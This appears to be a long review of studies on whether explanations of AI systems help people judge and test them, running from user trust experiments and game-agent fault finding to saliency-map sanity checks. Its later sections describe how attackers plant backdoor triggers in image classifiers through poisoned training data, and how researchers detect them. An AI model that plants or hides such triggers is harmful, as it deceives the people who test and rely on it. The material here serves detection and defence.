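Buçinca and colleagues also ran a proxy task, an artificial exercise that stands in for the real one, in which 183 people had to predict the AI's answer instead of giving their own. They predicted equally well with both explanations (64%), and this time they preferred the similar plates, by 62% to 38%. A team that had run only the proxy task would have found no difference in performance and the opposite preference. The researchers suspect that effort explains the reversal, because predicting the AI's answer forces people to study the explanation, and they then prefer the one that takes less thought. People making their own decisions can accept the advice without thinking hard.

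Even interviewing people can change the result. When 11 other people did the real task while thinking aloud, 8 preferred the similar plates, as people in the proxy task had. Talking about the explanations may have made them pay more attention.

### Explanations with little or nothing in them

If people often accept explanations without thinking about them, a sentence that only looks like an explanation might earn as much trust as a real one. Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested this in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, using a mock-up of a diet app. Thirty people, in three groups of ten, planned meals for an imaginary mother who dislikes salad. One group saw no explanations, one saw real ones, and one saw "placebic" explanations, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm."

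Two of the ten people without explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine in the group with placebic (empty) explanations and all ten in the group with real ones. Eight people in each group that received explanations thought their scope and content were just right. These answers, which resemble those a satisfaction scale collects, were about the same for real and placebic explanations.

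The app recommended salad for lunch. Nobody in the group without an explanation chose it, but four people in each of the other groups did. However, the placebic text for the meals also included a promise that the recommended one would give the best result. The reason given for this, that the algorithm had calculated it, was empty, but the promise was still a claim and may have persuaded people to choose the salad. Some participants mentioned it when they explained their choices. With only ten people in each group, the researchers rightly reported no significance tests.

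People do not always fall for such explanations. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people whether Eurovision songs had been winners or losers. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave a bogus explanation than when it gave none. Perhaps people resist more easily when they already have an opinion about the song.

Real explanations can also make people too ready to accept an AI's advice. Bansal and colleagues (2021) studied AI advice on two tasks, judging the sentiment of a text and solving logic problems. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) reports that people working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but that showing the AI's confidence without any explanation helped just as much. The explanations tended to make people accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

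### Inaccurate explanations that users marked down

Ratings may still carry some information. Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity*, tested an AI system that answers questions about cooking videos, such as whether the person cut the orange on the plate. Its explanations mark the relevant stretches of video and list the actions, objects and places the system detected there. The researchers recruited 160 people in four groups. One group had no AI, one saw only the AI's answers, one saw the answers with their real explanations, and one saw the answers with explanations taken from other questions. The answers were the same in all three AI groups, and 80% of them were right.

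People with the real explanations made fewer errors than any other group. Those with the wrong explanations made more errors than people who had none. They also agreed with the AI less often and gave their explanations lower usefulness ratings than the real ones received, so the ratings did distinguish good explanations from bad ones.

This is only partly reassuring, for two reasons. First, the wrong explanations were easy to catch. A user who clicked on a marked stretch of video could see that it had nothing to do with the orange, and the researchers revealed the correct answer after every question. The experiment did not include false explanations that look entirely sensible, like the neat outline around the vehicle in the invented example. Second, users assumed that faulty explanations meant faulty answers, and rejected correct ones. Their rate of agreement with the system dropped while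 its accuracy stayed at 80%, so the agreement rate would have misled anyone who used it to estimate reliability.

Accurate explanations did not help people predict the AI's later answers, and the groups' estimates of its accuracy did not differ significantly. In an earlier experiment on image classification, *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found that people underestimated a system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. A faithful explanation could therefore lead users to underestimate an accurate model if the model works in a strange way that makes little sense to them.

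### Can the person check the answer?

Fok and Weld have a theory that would explain many of these results. They argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. A person who can't check the answers can accept them all and do as well as the AI, or ignore them all and do as well as they would alone, but neither policy makes the pair better than its stronger member.

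Suppose instead that the explanation always reveals whether the answer is right. The person keeps the right answers and solves the remaining problems unaided. If the AI is right with probability a and the person with probability h, and the person does no worse on the problems that the AI gets wrong, their joint accuracy is

a + (1 − a)h

The combined accuracy is higher than both the AI's accuracy, a, and the person's, h, unless one of them is 0 or 1. In Fok and Weld's example, an AI that is right only 10% of the time raises a person's accuracy from 80% to 82%, as long as its mistakes are obvious.

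Their favourite example is a maze. The AI is asked whether any path leads from the entrance to the exit, and it answers yes and draws one. Finding a path may take a long search, but anyone can follow the drawn line and see whether it crosses a wall. If it doesn't, the answer is right even if the AI guessed and a separate program drew the line afterwards, so faithfulness is irrelevant here.

The check can't show that a maze has no path. A line that goes through a wall proves that the explanation is bad, but the maze may have another path. If the AI answers that there is no path, it has nothing to draw. How much a drawing helps also depends on the question. If a maze has three exits and the AI says which is nearest, Fok and Weld expect that drawing the path to that exit would help very little, whereas drawing the shortest path to each exit would let the person compare them.

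A heat map can sometimes let the user check the AI's answer, as the line through the maze does. If the vehicle detector reports a vehicle in thick forest and the heat map marks a patch behind a tree, the user can look there and perhaps see a wheel. On a medical scan, a mark shows a doctor where to look but usually not whether the shadow there is cancer. Fok and Weld accept that a mark outside the lung should make a doctor doubt a diagnosis of lung cancer. But an AI can be right or wrong whether or not it marks a sensible place.

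If an explanation marks a part of the input that seems irrelevant, the user may reject a correct answer, but an engineer can still use the mark to look for a fault. Fok and Weld limit their claim to decisions about single cases and say that faithful explanations may well be useful for debugging.

Fok and Weld support the theory with a table of 29 tasks from earlier studies. In the five where they judge that the explanation allowed checking, the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24, the pair did not. In the remaining three, which include both of Bansal's tasks, it is unclear whether the explanations caused the improvement. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed checking, after the results were known. They also describe checkability as a matter of degree, which makes the theory harder to refute. A fairer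 test would have independent judges rate how checkable the explanations are before anyone runs the experiment.

The theory does fit the later used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues (2026), where written explanations did not help people tell good advice from bad. A buyer can hardly prove from a paragraph that a price is fair. The theory also fits the churro result, since the similar plates allowed a partial check.

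Explanations that people can check could also help testers count failures faster. If tracing a drawn path takes ten seconds and solving the maze takes two minutes, a tester can score twelve times as many positive answers in the same time, but still has to solve the maze to score a negative answer.

Fok and Weld also object to the usual definition of appropriate reliance, because nobody can apply it until the outcome is known. They would call reliance appropriate if a person follows the AI whenever it is *expected* to do better than that person, and test results can supply that expectation. Suppose a person spots vehicles with 70% accuracy in any scene, while the detector is right on 98% of forest photographs and 60% of desert ones. The person should accept the detector's answers in the forest and use their own eyes in the desert. If half the photographs come from each, the person will be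 right 84% of the time, compared with 79% for the detector alone. They can do this using the tester's separate figures for forest and desert, without a heat map.

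## Game-playing agents: using explanations to find reasoning faults

Another team in DARPA's programme, at Oregon State University, asked people to find out what was wrong with an AI agent, a task the bottle-opening study had not included for its robot. The team named its project for acceptance testing, the check that a customer makes before taking a system into use. It wanted people to be able to say when they would let an agent play a strategy game for them. It began by measuring how well people understood an agent and ended by counting the faults they found in one.

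### Reward bars and saliency maps

*Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) describes the first study, for which the researchers wrote a simple game. The agent controls a tank surrounded by four quadrants. At each of 14 decision points, the tank must attack one object. It gains points for harming enemies and loses points for harming friends.

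The agent learned by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by points, over 30,000 games. For each possible attack it predicts the points it will collect from then on, separately for six types of reward, such as damage to enemy forts and damage to friendly forts. It then adds them up:

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

Here Q(s, a) is the predicted total for action a in game state s, and c runs over the six types. The agent takes the action with the highest total. Suppose that attacking a large fort is worth +120 for harm to enemies and −30 for harm to friends, while attacking a small fort is worth +90 and −10. The totals are 90 and 80, so the tank attacks the large fort. Reward bars show these parts for each action. They faithfully show the numbers the agent uses to compare actions, but not where those numbers come from.

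The second type of explanation was a saliency map, which marks the parts of the input said to have influenced the output most. The researchers changed one property of one object at a time, for example turning an enemy into a friend or a large fort into a small one, and recorded how much the predicted reward changed. The more the predicted reward changed, the brighter the object appeared on the map.

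The 124 participants had never taken an AI course. One group saw no explanations, one saw saliency maps, one saw reward bars, and one saw both. At the end everyone described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions. Only the group with both explanations scored significantly higher than the group with none (p = 0.005). When the researchers pooled the groups, people who saw reward bars scored significantly higher than people who didn't (p = 0.012), while the advantage of those who saw saliency maps was less certain (p = 0.086).

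The scoring limits what a tester can conclude from this. For full marks, a participant had to say that the agent acts consistently, maximises its score, attacks enemies and not friends, and prefers large, healthy targets. These were the principles the designers wanted the agent to follow, so a participant could get 100% by describing the intended agent, without noticing any departure from the design. Noticing something subtler earned only a small bonus.

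Participants also predicted the agent's target at each decision point before seeing its choice, and no type of explanation consistently led to the best predictions. At three of the 14 points, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with none did best. One participant with both explanations tried to weigh the tank's health, the objects' allegiance and the enemies' health, and chose the wrong quadrant, while one without explanations picked the weakest enemy and was right. At two other points, no group did better than the 25% expected from guessing.

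Reward bars did seem to help people understand one odd habit: the agent ignored enemy tanks unless a tank was the only enemy on the map. Most people expected it to rescue a friendly city under attack, but those who had seen the bars were more likely to realise that destroying a fort earned a higher reward. They also rated the task as significantly more mentally demanding than people who had only saliency maps.

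### A fault that did not show in play

The agent had a defect that Anderson and colleagues call paranoia. It predicted heavy losses from harm to friends even when it was about to attack an enemy. It learned this during training, when it sometimes chose targets at random to explore and so sometimes hit its own side. Its predictions included the losses from those accidents. The random choices stopped after training, but the predictions did not change.

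Only eight of the 124 participants showed that they had noticed, and all eight had seen reward bars. One wrote that the agent "appears to be afraid" of future maps full of friendly forts.

A tester who only counted failures would probably have missed this defect, even over hundreds of games, because the trained agent appeared never to attack a friend when it had another option. But the agent still used the faulty numbers every time it compared targets, and in a new version of the game they might lead it to choose the wrong target. An explanation could reveal the defect before it caused a failure, although most of the people who saw the reward bars missed it.

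### Showing the agent's predictions

In *From “No Clear Winner” to an Effective XAI Process*, Dodge, Anderson and colleagues recount suspecting that people struggled to understand the agent as a coherent whole because it lacked a coherent model of its world. So they built a second agent, which plans by predicting what will happen next.

The agent plays a custom game made with StarCraft II. Two AI players buy buildings that produce troops, which march down two lanes and fight without further orders. A player wins by destroying one of the other's bases. Before each purchase, the agent ranks its options, keeps the best 20, predicts the opponent's 10 most promising replies, and predicts the state of the game after each pair of purchase and reply. It repeats this for one more step, estimates its chance of winning from each resulting position, and works backwards to find the purchase that does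 best against strong replies. The explanation is a drawing of part of this tree of predicted futures.

The second study, *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)* (Dodge, Khanna and colleagues, 2021), gave eleven people this tree and another eleven a cut-down version with only the possible purchases and one value for each. An agent without a look-ahead model could have shown no more than the cut-down version. Both groups watched the same look-ahead agent make the same moves, so the study compares two explanations rather than two kinds of agent.

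People with the tree made nine bug reports that drew on the explanation, and people with the stump made four. More importantly, all four reports from the stump group questioned the agent's strategy, such as its failure to spend its remaining money. Some reports from the tree group did too, but others said a specific prediction was wrong, such as the number of marines. Anyone can check a report of a wrong prediction by watching the next round.

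The difference between nine and four is still small, and a bug report did not have to be correct to count. Even remarks that the explanation was confusing counted as bug reports.

The tree also misled some people. In an earlier trial with 11 participants, several were sure they could see the agent's long-term plan. One felt "certain" that it meant to destroy the enemy's bottom base. The agent looked only two states ahead, so the tree could not have shown a long-term plan even if the agent had one.

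### After-Action Review for AI

By then the researchers had noticed that participants were doing two jobs. They had to understand the agent, and they also had to invent a method for studying it. The US Army had faced a similar problem with soldiers' training exercises, and in the 1970s it devised the after-action review, a structured discussion of what was supposed to happen, what did happen and why. The Oregon State team adapted this for AI agents. A facilitator runs the session and an assessor judges the agent, in seven steps:

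1. The facilitator explains the game and the rules of the evaluation.
2. The facilitator explains what the agent is trying to achieve.
3. Before a decision, the assessor says what should happen next.
4. The assessor watches the decision and describes what actually happened.
5. The assessor explains why it happened, with the agent's explanation to consult.
6. The assessor says what they would change in the agent's decision. An early version also asked whether they would let the agent make such decisions for them.
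7. After the last decision, the assessor draws general lessons about what went well, what didn't and what the agent could do differently.

Steps 3 to 6 repeat for each decision. The researchers ask for a prediction first so that the assessor thinks about the right move before seeing the agent's, instead of passively accepting it. In the food-photograph experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people seemed to study explanations more closely when they had to predict the AI's answer, which suggests that this precaution makes sense.

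In *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022) tested the procedure in a controlled experiment with 65 people who had at least ten hours' experience of strategy games and no training in AI. A coin toss determined who used the review procedure (33 people) and who did not (32). Everyone watched the same agent lose the same game and saw the same explanations at two decision points. The researchers told them to look for problems and said that anything they thought was a problem counted as one.

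The explanations contained ten known faults. Five were in the agent's predictions of what would happen, such as a damaged base regaining health, which the rules forbid. The other five were mostly in its estimates of who would win. In one case the agent estimated its chance of winning at above 99% after buying one marine and at 0.1% after buying two.

For each fault, a participant could earn one point for marking the right place in the explanation and one for describing the fault correctly, with half a point for a partial description. Recall was the points earned divided by 20, the most anyone could earn. Precision was the points divided by twice the number of reports. Someone who filed 12 reports, fully identified two faults and located a third without describing it would have five points, for a recall of 5/20 (25%) and a precision of 5/24 (21%). The averages were as follows:

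| | With the review procedure | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Problem reports per person | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Recall | 23.3% | 8.0% |
| Precision | 17.9% | 11.6% |

All three differences were significant, though the one in precision only just (p = 0.046). People who file twice as many reports would normally catch more faults but also raise more false alarms, so a rise in both recall and precision is impressive. The odds of finding any particular fault were almost six times as high with the procedure. Khanna and colleagues describe this as being almost six times as likely to find the fault, but a ratio of odds can be larger than the ratio of probabilities. If 40% of one group and 10% of the other find a fault, the odds are 2 to 3 and 1 to 9, a ratio of six, although the first group is only four times as likely to find it. Average recall was about three times as high with the procedure.

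### Where the improvement came from

Both groups had the same explanations, so the gain came from the review procedure. This is a problem for anyone who evaluates explanations separately from how people use them. Recall with the same tree diagram was 8% or 23% depending on what people did with it, and an evaluator who saw only the 8% figure might have rejected the diagram.

The experiment can't show which part of the procedure helped. People who used it had to explain why the agent acted as it did and say what they would change. They could also label the problems they found, and they had to finish each row of the diagram before starting the next. They spent significantly more time on the task, which may account for some of the improvement. The comparison group also did some of the procedure, since it received the same tutorial and predicted the agent's moves.

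Participants who labelled problems with terms from AI, arithmetic or the game tended to find more faults. Some of them checked whether the numbers in the diagram added up. One participant objected that there should be nine marines but the picture showed only six. This is a correlation, however, and people who were good at spotting faults may simply have written better labels.

The experiment also does not measure how much the explanations contributed, because no group worked without them. Such a group would have needed a different task, since only the explanation displayed the predictions that contained the faults, and participants reported faults by clicking on the explanation. In a fair comparison, other testers might have spent the same two hours with raw logs of the agent's predictions, or with a program that checks those predictions against the rules of the game.

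A program of that kind would have been a strong competitor, because the researchers had used one to find the faults. They wrote scripts that searched for predictions the rules made impossible, then checked the results by hand. A script can search every decision in every game for faults like these. People are more likely to be useful for finding faults that no written rule describes, but the experiment didn't test how well they find those.

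### From faults found to a failure rate

An engineer deciding whether to accept the agent would want to know how often it loses or makes a bad purchase, but the list of faults doesn't show either. The researchers chose the two decision points because they contained faults, so the number of faults there can't be used to estimate the number elsewhere. A wrong prediction also may not lead to a wrong move. The diagram showed the agent's best two options, a middling one and its worst two, and a mistake about an option the agent would reject anyway might never make it lose a game.

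The recall figures are harder to apply to ordinary testing because the researchers exaggerated nine of the ten faults. All ten arose naturally in training, but pilot participants rarely noticed the subtler ones. In one prediction, for example, the researchers raised the number of marines until the agent expected 21 where at most four were possible. They left the tenth fault unchanged, and none of the 32 people without the review procedure found it. One fault is too few to generalise from, and the amount of exaggeration showed no clear effect on the results, but recall on an unaltered agent could well be lower.

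Even a recall of 23% is low for acceptance testing by one person, because a report of no faults would be only weak evidence that there are none. If ten assessors each had an independent 23% chance of finding a given fault, there would be a 93% chance that at least one of them found it (1 − 0.77¹⁰), compared with 57% at a recall of 8%. The real chance would be lower, because faults that are hard for one person to find tend to be hard for others too. The ten assessors would also give the engineer about 130 reports, most of them duplicates, disagreements about strategy or mistakes.

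That sorting takes effort, and the experiment doesn't fully show how much. No group reviewed a sound agent, so it is unclear how many problems people would report in an agent that had none. Participants also knew that their agent was going to lose.

Another difficulty is that the full tree is far too large for anyone to read. Khanna and colleagues cut it down to a part that contained the faults. In the second study, ten of the 21 people whose screen recordings survived only panned and zoomed the diagram, so about half of the users may never see what the designers leave out of the first view. *Why did my AI agent lose?* (Tabatabai, Ruangrotsakun and colleagues, 2021) addressed how to scale the review process. The tool described in XAITK's *After Action Review for AI (AARfAI)* summarizes a whole game to help users find reasoning faults, and also helps them find the decision that lost it. Such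 summaries could show how often a fault recurs, which would help a tester estimate the rate of faulty predictions, though not the rate of lost games.

### Testing what a saliency map suggests

Unlike most saliency maps, the tree diagram contains claims that the next round can prove false. A bright area around an object in a saliency map shows that the object affected the agent's output, but the viewer has to guess why.

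Sometimes a saliency map is enough to reveal a fault. Anderson and colleagues cite an experiment by Greydanus and others, who added "hint pixels" to the frames of a game and trained agents that relied on them. Saliency maps helped people without AI expertise recognise these agents, because the maps highlighted the hints instead of the game. The viewers could see this without a theory of the agent's strategy.

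Claims about strategy need more evidence. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2020) reviewed how researchers had used saliency maps of game-playing agents. They found that many of the resulting explanations were subjective and unfalsifiable. They turned such claims into hypotheses about Atari games and tested them by changing the game.

One case was Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks and scores quickly once the ball gets through a tunnel to the other side. A map that is bright around the tunnel suggests that the agent has learned to aim for tunnels. If so, the bright patch should move when the tunnel does. When the researchers moved the tunnel by rearranging the bricks, the patch did not reliably move with it. The agent had responded to that part of the screen, but the viewer had only inferred that it was aiming for tunnels.

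Atrey, Clary and Jensen conclude that saliency maps are more useful for exploring an agent's behavior than for explaining it. A tester should therefore use such a map, like the vehicle detector's heat map, to form a hypothesis and then test it. The test is needed even when technical checks show that the map is faithful to the model, because a viewer can still misread the map.

### Brittle agents and stubborn beliefs

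Charles River Analytics, another of DARPA's teams, built such experiments into its explanations. According to Gunning and Aha, its software looked inside a trained system for concepts that people use, systematically added or removed them, and learned a causal model of their effects. The software then based its explanations on that model.

*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021), the team's report on its experience, describes many agents that seemed to perform very well but turned out to be extremely brittle and poorly suited to explanation. If small changes to the game ruin an agent's play, the agent may have no general strategy to explain, and a tester should be suspicious of a neat account of one. Causal models allowed rich explanations, but the team found that these were not always straightforward to present to people.

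The report also says that people formed "fantastically wrong" mental models of AI systems and that these were often hard to break. This is a problem for acceptance testing, because users with a firm but mistaken model of an agent may see no reason to test it where it fails. Asking them to predict each decision may not correct the model, even though it shows them when the agent does something they didn't expect. Anderson and colleagues' participants made 14 predictions and saw the agent's real choice after each one, but there was no evidence that any group's predictions improved.

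## Image classifiers with planted faults: whether explanations reveal them

The Oregon State team made its saliency maps by changing one property of one object at a time, which worked because its game kept a list of objects. A photograph has only pixels, so saliency maps for image classifiers usually measure how sensitive the classifier is to each pixel. Researchers have tested whether such maps help a tester by building classifiers with known faults, then checking whether the maps reveal the faults and whether people using the maps find them.

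### How a gradient saliency map works

An image classifier calculates a score for each possible class and answers with the class that scores highest. A gradient saliency map shows how much one class's score would change if each pixel changed slightly:

E(x) = ∂S(x)/∂x

Here x is the list of pixel values and S(x) is the score. Suppose the invented vehicle detector gives a photograph a vehicle score of 4.00. Brightening one pixel on a wheel by 0.01 raises the score to 4.03, so the gradient there is 3. Brightening a pixel in the sky by the same amount instead lowers the score to 3.99, so the gradient there is −1. In a map that ignores signs, the wheel pixel is three times as bright as the sky pixel. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 pixel values, and software calculates the gradients for all of them in one backward pass through the network.

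The gradient describes only the effect of small changes. If the wheel has already pushed the score as high as it will go, brightening one of its pixels will hardly matter, and the map will be dark there even if the detector would fail without the wheel. Gradient maps also tend to look noisy. Researchers have developed variants to deal with these problems. SmoothGrad adds random noise to several copies of the photograph and averages their maps. Gradient-times-input multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value, and integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the photograph. Guided backpropagation discards negative values on the way back through the network, which leaves crisp outlines.

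A much simpler program can draw the crisp outlines that make some saliency maps look convincing. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared several saliency methods with an edge detector, which marks abrupt changes in brightness. The edge detector uses neither the classifier nor its training data, yet its pictures were strikingly similar to some of the saliency maps. It would draw a neat outline around a truck on plain sand regardless of what the vehicle detector had responded to.

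### Replacing the trained weights with random ones

A network stores what it learns in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A map that explains what the network has learned should therefore change when the weights change. For a model with two pixels and the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is (w₁, w₂), so changing the weights changes the gradient map.

Adebayo and colleagues turned this into a test. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back to the input, and compared the map with the original after each step. In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a new network on the result. This network memorised over 95% of the shuffled labels but did no better than guessing on new pictures, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

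The plain gradient passed, as did GradCAM, which makes a coarse map from the network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation failed, as did Guided GradCAM, which combines it with GradCAM, because their maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random. Maps that depend so little on what the model has learned can't help an engineer debug it.

Integrated gradients and gradient-times-input had mixed results, and the two-pixel model shows why. Suppose its weights are 2 and −3 and its pixels are 0.9 and 0. Gradient-times-input gives 1.8 and 0. With random weights of −1 and 5, it gives −0.9 and 0. If the map ignores signs, the first pixel is bright and the second dark in both cases, because the second pixel is black. In the real experiments, the shape of a bird was still visible after the researchers randomised several blocks of layers, although the pattern of positive and negative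 values was unrelated to the original.

Passing this test shows only that the map depends on the model's weights, so a pass is less informative than a failure. Random static would pass if its pattern depended on the weights, and it would explain nothing. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the test to a newer type of image classifier. It goes too far in taking the low similarity after randomisation as a sign that the marked regions are "indeed what the model sees".

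Critics have also questioned what failing the test means. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the result depends on the pictures and the task. Its experiments used pictures with several objects, such as a digit and a shape, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed on these pictures, as the plain gradient did, because its maps marked the relevant object and looked different from a random network's maps. When a photograph contains a single object, there is little else for a map to mark, so a trained and a random network may produce similar maps for that reason alone.

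This criticism makes the test less useful for ranking methods in general, but guided backpropagation still fails the test on ordinary photographs, where its maps stayed the same. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, still repeats the original conclusion about that method. An engineer would do best to run the test on the photographs they plan to examine.

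### Why researchers plant faults

A map can depend on the weights and still fail to reveal a fault. To measure how often maps reveal faults, researchers need to know what the tester should find, and they know this when they plant the fault. They can also train the same model without the fault and count false alarms, which was not possible in the StarCraft experiment.

Researchers usually plant a fault by altering the training data, and then have to check that the model has learned it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) define a score for this. They take pictures that the model does not assign to a certain class, add the suspicious feature to each, and measure the fraction that switch to that class. For example, if adding a forest track to 100 photographs without vehicles makes the vehicle detector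 report a vehicle in 90 of them, the score is 0.90. They called a model faulty if it scored above 0.85, and sound if it scored below 0.10 for every class and feature they tested.

### When the tester knows what to look for

In some experiments, the tester, or the person who scores the maps, knows which fault to expect. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, trained a classifier on birds pasted onto sky and dogs pasted onto bamboo forest. The classifier then labelled 97% of empty backgrounds as the matching animal, so it had learned the backgrounds. The researchers compared the maps of 15 explanation methods with a mask that put all the importance on the background, using a similarity score from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two below 0.08.

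They also used a more lenient mask, weighted by each method's map for the background alone. All 15 methods scored at least 0.78 on it, and VarGrad, one of the two that had failed on the strict mask, scored highest, at 0.98. The strict score is better evidence because the lenient one partly measures how consistent each method's maps are with each other. Even so, most methods revealed that the background mattered.

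The methods did worse on other faults. When the researchers flipped 10% of the training labels, the map for a mislabelled picture looked much the same as the map from a model trained with the right label (similarity 0.73 to 0.99). Some methods that alter the backward pass were also unaffected by the weights of the network's upper layers, so they could not reveal a software bug that had reset those weights.

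In the same project, 54 people acted as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs, the model's answers and one of three types of map, then rated from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend the model for sale. With the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, the median rating was 4 for a sound model and 2 for one that relied on backgrounds. With integrated gradients, it was 3 for both. Most people noticed that the background model's maps did not mark what they expected, but some still recommended it. They rejected the model with mislabelled training data more firmly, with medians of 1 or 2, but mainly because its answers were visibly wrong, which they could have seen without a map.

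The 2022 study planted three features: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. One model learned from hand X-rays that had the tag whenever the child had not reached puberty. Real medical classifiers have picked up similar shortcuts. On X-rays with the tag, the maps' similarity to a mask that marked only the tag was 0.65 to 0.81. No explanation reliably revealed the blur, even though the researchers knew it was there.

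The maps also gave false positives. When Adebayo and colleagues gave a sound model pictures with the tag added, the maps still resembled the tag-only mask, even though the model did not use the tag. The similarity ranged from 0.41 to 0.81 across three sets of pictures. The maps may have marked the tag because of its sharp edges, as an edge detector would.

A tester who already suspects the tag can check it better by adding tags to 100 X-rays and counting how many change class. The researchers used this test to confirm that their planted faults had worked, and it requires no explanation. The maps are therefore most successful when the tester already suspects the fault and has the least need for them.

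### When the tester does not know

A tester who has never thought of hospital tags may examine only X-rays without them. A map of such an X-ray can't mark a tag, so the only possible clue is that the faulty model's map looks odd in some other way. On hand X-rays without the tag, the guided backpropagation maps of the faulty and sound models had a similarity of 0.75, so the fault changed the maps little. The plain gradient maps differed more, with a similarity of only 0.37. But a tester normally has no sound copy of the model for comparison, and the difference would not show that a tag was the cause.

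In a separate experiment, 200 people rated on the same scale whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. About half of them had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers warned one group about possible spurious correlations and did not warn the other. Besides SmoothGrad maps, they tested two other types of explanation. TCAV measures how much a class depends on a concept that the user names, such as stripes, and influence functions pick out the training pictures that affected an answer most. The median ratings were as follows:

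| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

TCAV was the only explanation that led people to reject the faulty model, and it did so only when they had been warned. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the tools are of doubtful use for finding unknown faults. The results are slightly better for the tools than that conclusion suggests, since people without a warning rated the faulty model one point lower than the sound one if they saw SmoothGrad maps or TCAV, while those without explanations rated the two the same. But the lower rating was still a median of 3, the middle of the scale, and a company might well release a model that its testers rated that way.

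*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion. It proposes a way to compare all types of explanation when the fault is unknown, and finds that some may reveal the fault. However, the people in the user study had to make a decision about a model, and a measurable difference between explanations helps with that only if someone notices it and interprets it correctly.

### Recognising a poisoned classifier

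Some unknown faults are deliberate. An attacker who can alter part of the training data may add a small pattern, called a trigger, to some pictures and give them all the same false label. The trained classifier works normally on clean pictures but gives that false label when the trigger is present. Counting failures on clean pictures will not expose this fault, however many pictures the tester uses.

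In *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken* (2020), Sun, Agarwal and Kolter present a tool that helps a person recognise a poisoned classifier without knowing its trigger. The work was part of a collaboration on detecting hidden triggers. The partners were DARPA's programme and TrojAI, a project of IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency.

The tool alters a photograph until the classifier changes its answer, and the person looks at what the tool added. For an ordinary network, these alterations look like meaningless noise. To make the answer less sensitive to tiny changes, the tool first adds random noise to many copies of the picture, cleans them with a denoising program and takes the classifier's most frequent answer. The alterations then have to be larger and are easier to see. In poisoned models they often contain dense patches of colour,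 which are much less common in clean models.

The person then pastes a suspicious patch onto other photographs. If the model's answer changes to the same class for most of them, the model is probably poisoned. In the user study, patches that people chose this way changed the answer 97% of the time on poisoned models and 6% of the time on clean ones. The tool is more useful to a tester than a heat map because the person can test a suspicion immediately.

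Fifteen people with a computer science background, split into three groups of five, judged whether classifiers from TrojAI's simplest set were poisoned. Each group used a different tool. The group with the full tool was right 89% of the time, the group with the same tool without smoothing 68%, and the group with saliency maps of clean pictures 52%. The low figure for saliency maps is expected, because a clean picture doesn't contain the trigger.

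Groups of five are very small, and even with an accuracy of 89%, most accusations may be false if poisoned classifiers are rare. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 classifiers on the market are poisoned, and that testers are wrong about 11% of both kinds. They would catch about nine of the ten but also accuse about 109 sound models, so only about 8% of the models they flagged would be poisoned. The tool also depends on the trigger being a patch. Sun and colleagues say that it can't be applied directly to triggers such as a colour filter or a slight warping of the whole picture. A black-and-white trigger on pictures of pandas left no obvious patch of colour, though the researchers still extracted a patch that worked.

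According to Turek, people using the tool did better than the automated detection systems available in September 2020. He gives no figures for this comparison, and the 89%, 68% and 52% compare three tools that people used, so the size of the advantage is unclear. He recommended that automated systems sort the models first and people make the final decision.

The comparison is now mainly of historical interest because automated detection has developed a lot since 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report on TrojAI, describes two main approaches. One looks for statistical oddities in the weights, which is fast but works much less well on large models. The other, trigger inversion, reconstructs the trigger from the model, as the Carnegie Mellon tool does with a person's help. It needs more computing power but was arguably the most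 successful approach in the project's competitive rounds. A detector built for images often fails on text, and moving to a new type of model took the teams considerable work.

### Twelve triggers and a thousand people

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, used planted triggers to compare many more explanation tools. They planted 12 triggers in a classifier with 1,000 classes. Four were patches, such as a smiley face that made the classifier answer "bullfrog". Four were visual styles, such as giving the whole picture the texture of elephant skin. Four were ordinary objects, so that the classifier might label a photograph containing a fork as a cicada. Some triggers were meant to work only on pictures of a particular subject. For example, a strawberry made the classifier label a red wolf as a goose, but was not meant to affect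 other animals. The classifier's accuracy on clean pictures fell by only 2.9 percentage points.

The researchers first tested 16 saliency tools on pictures that contained a patch trigger, which made the task easy. They measured how well each tool's map matched the patch's position. Most tools did little or no better than an edge detector.

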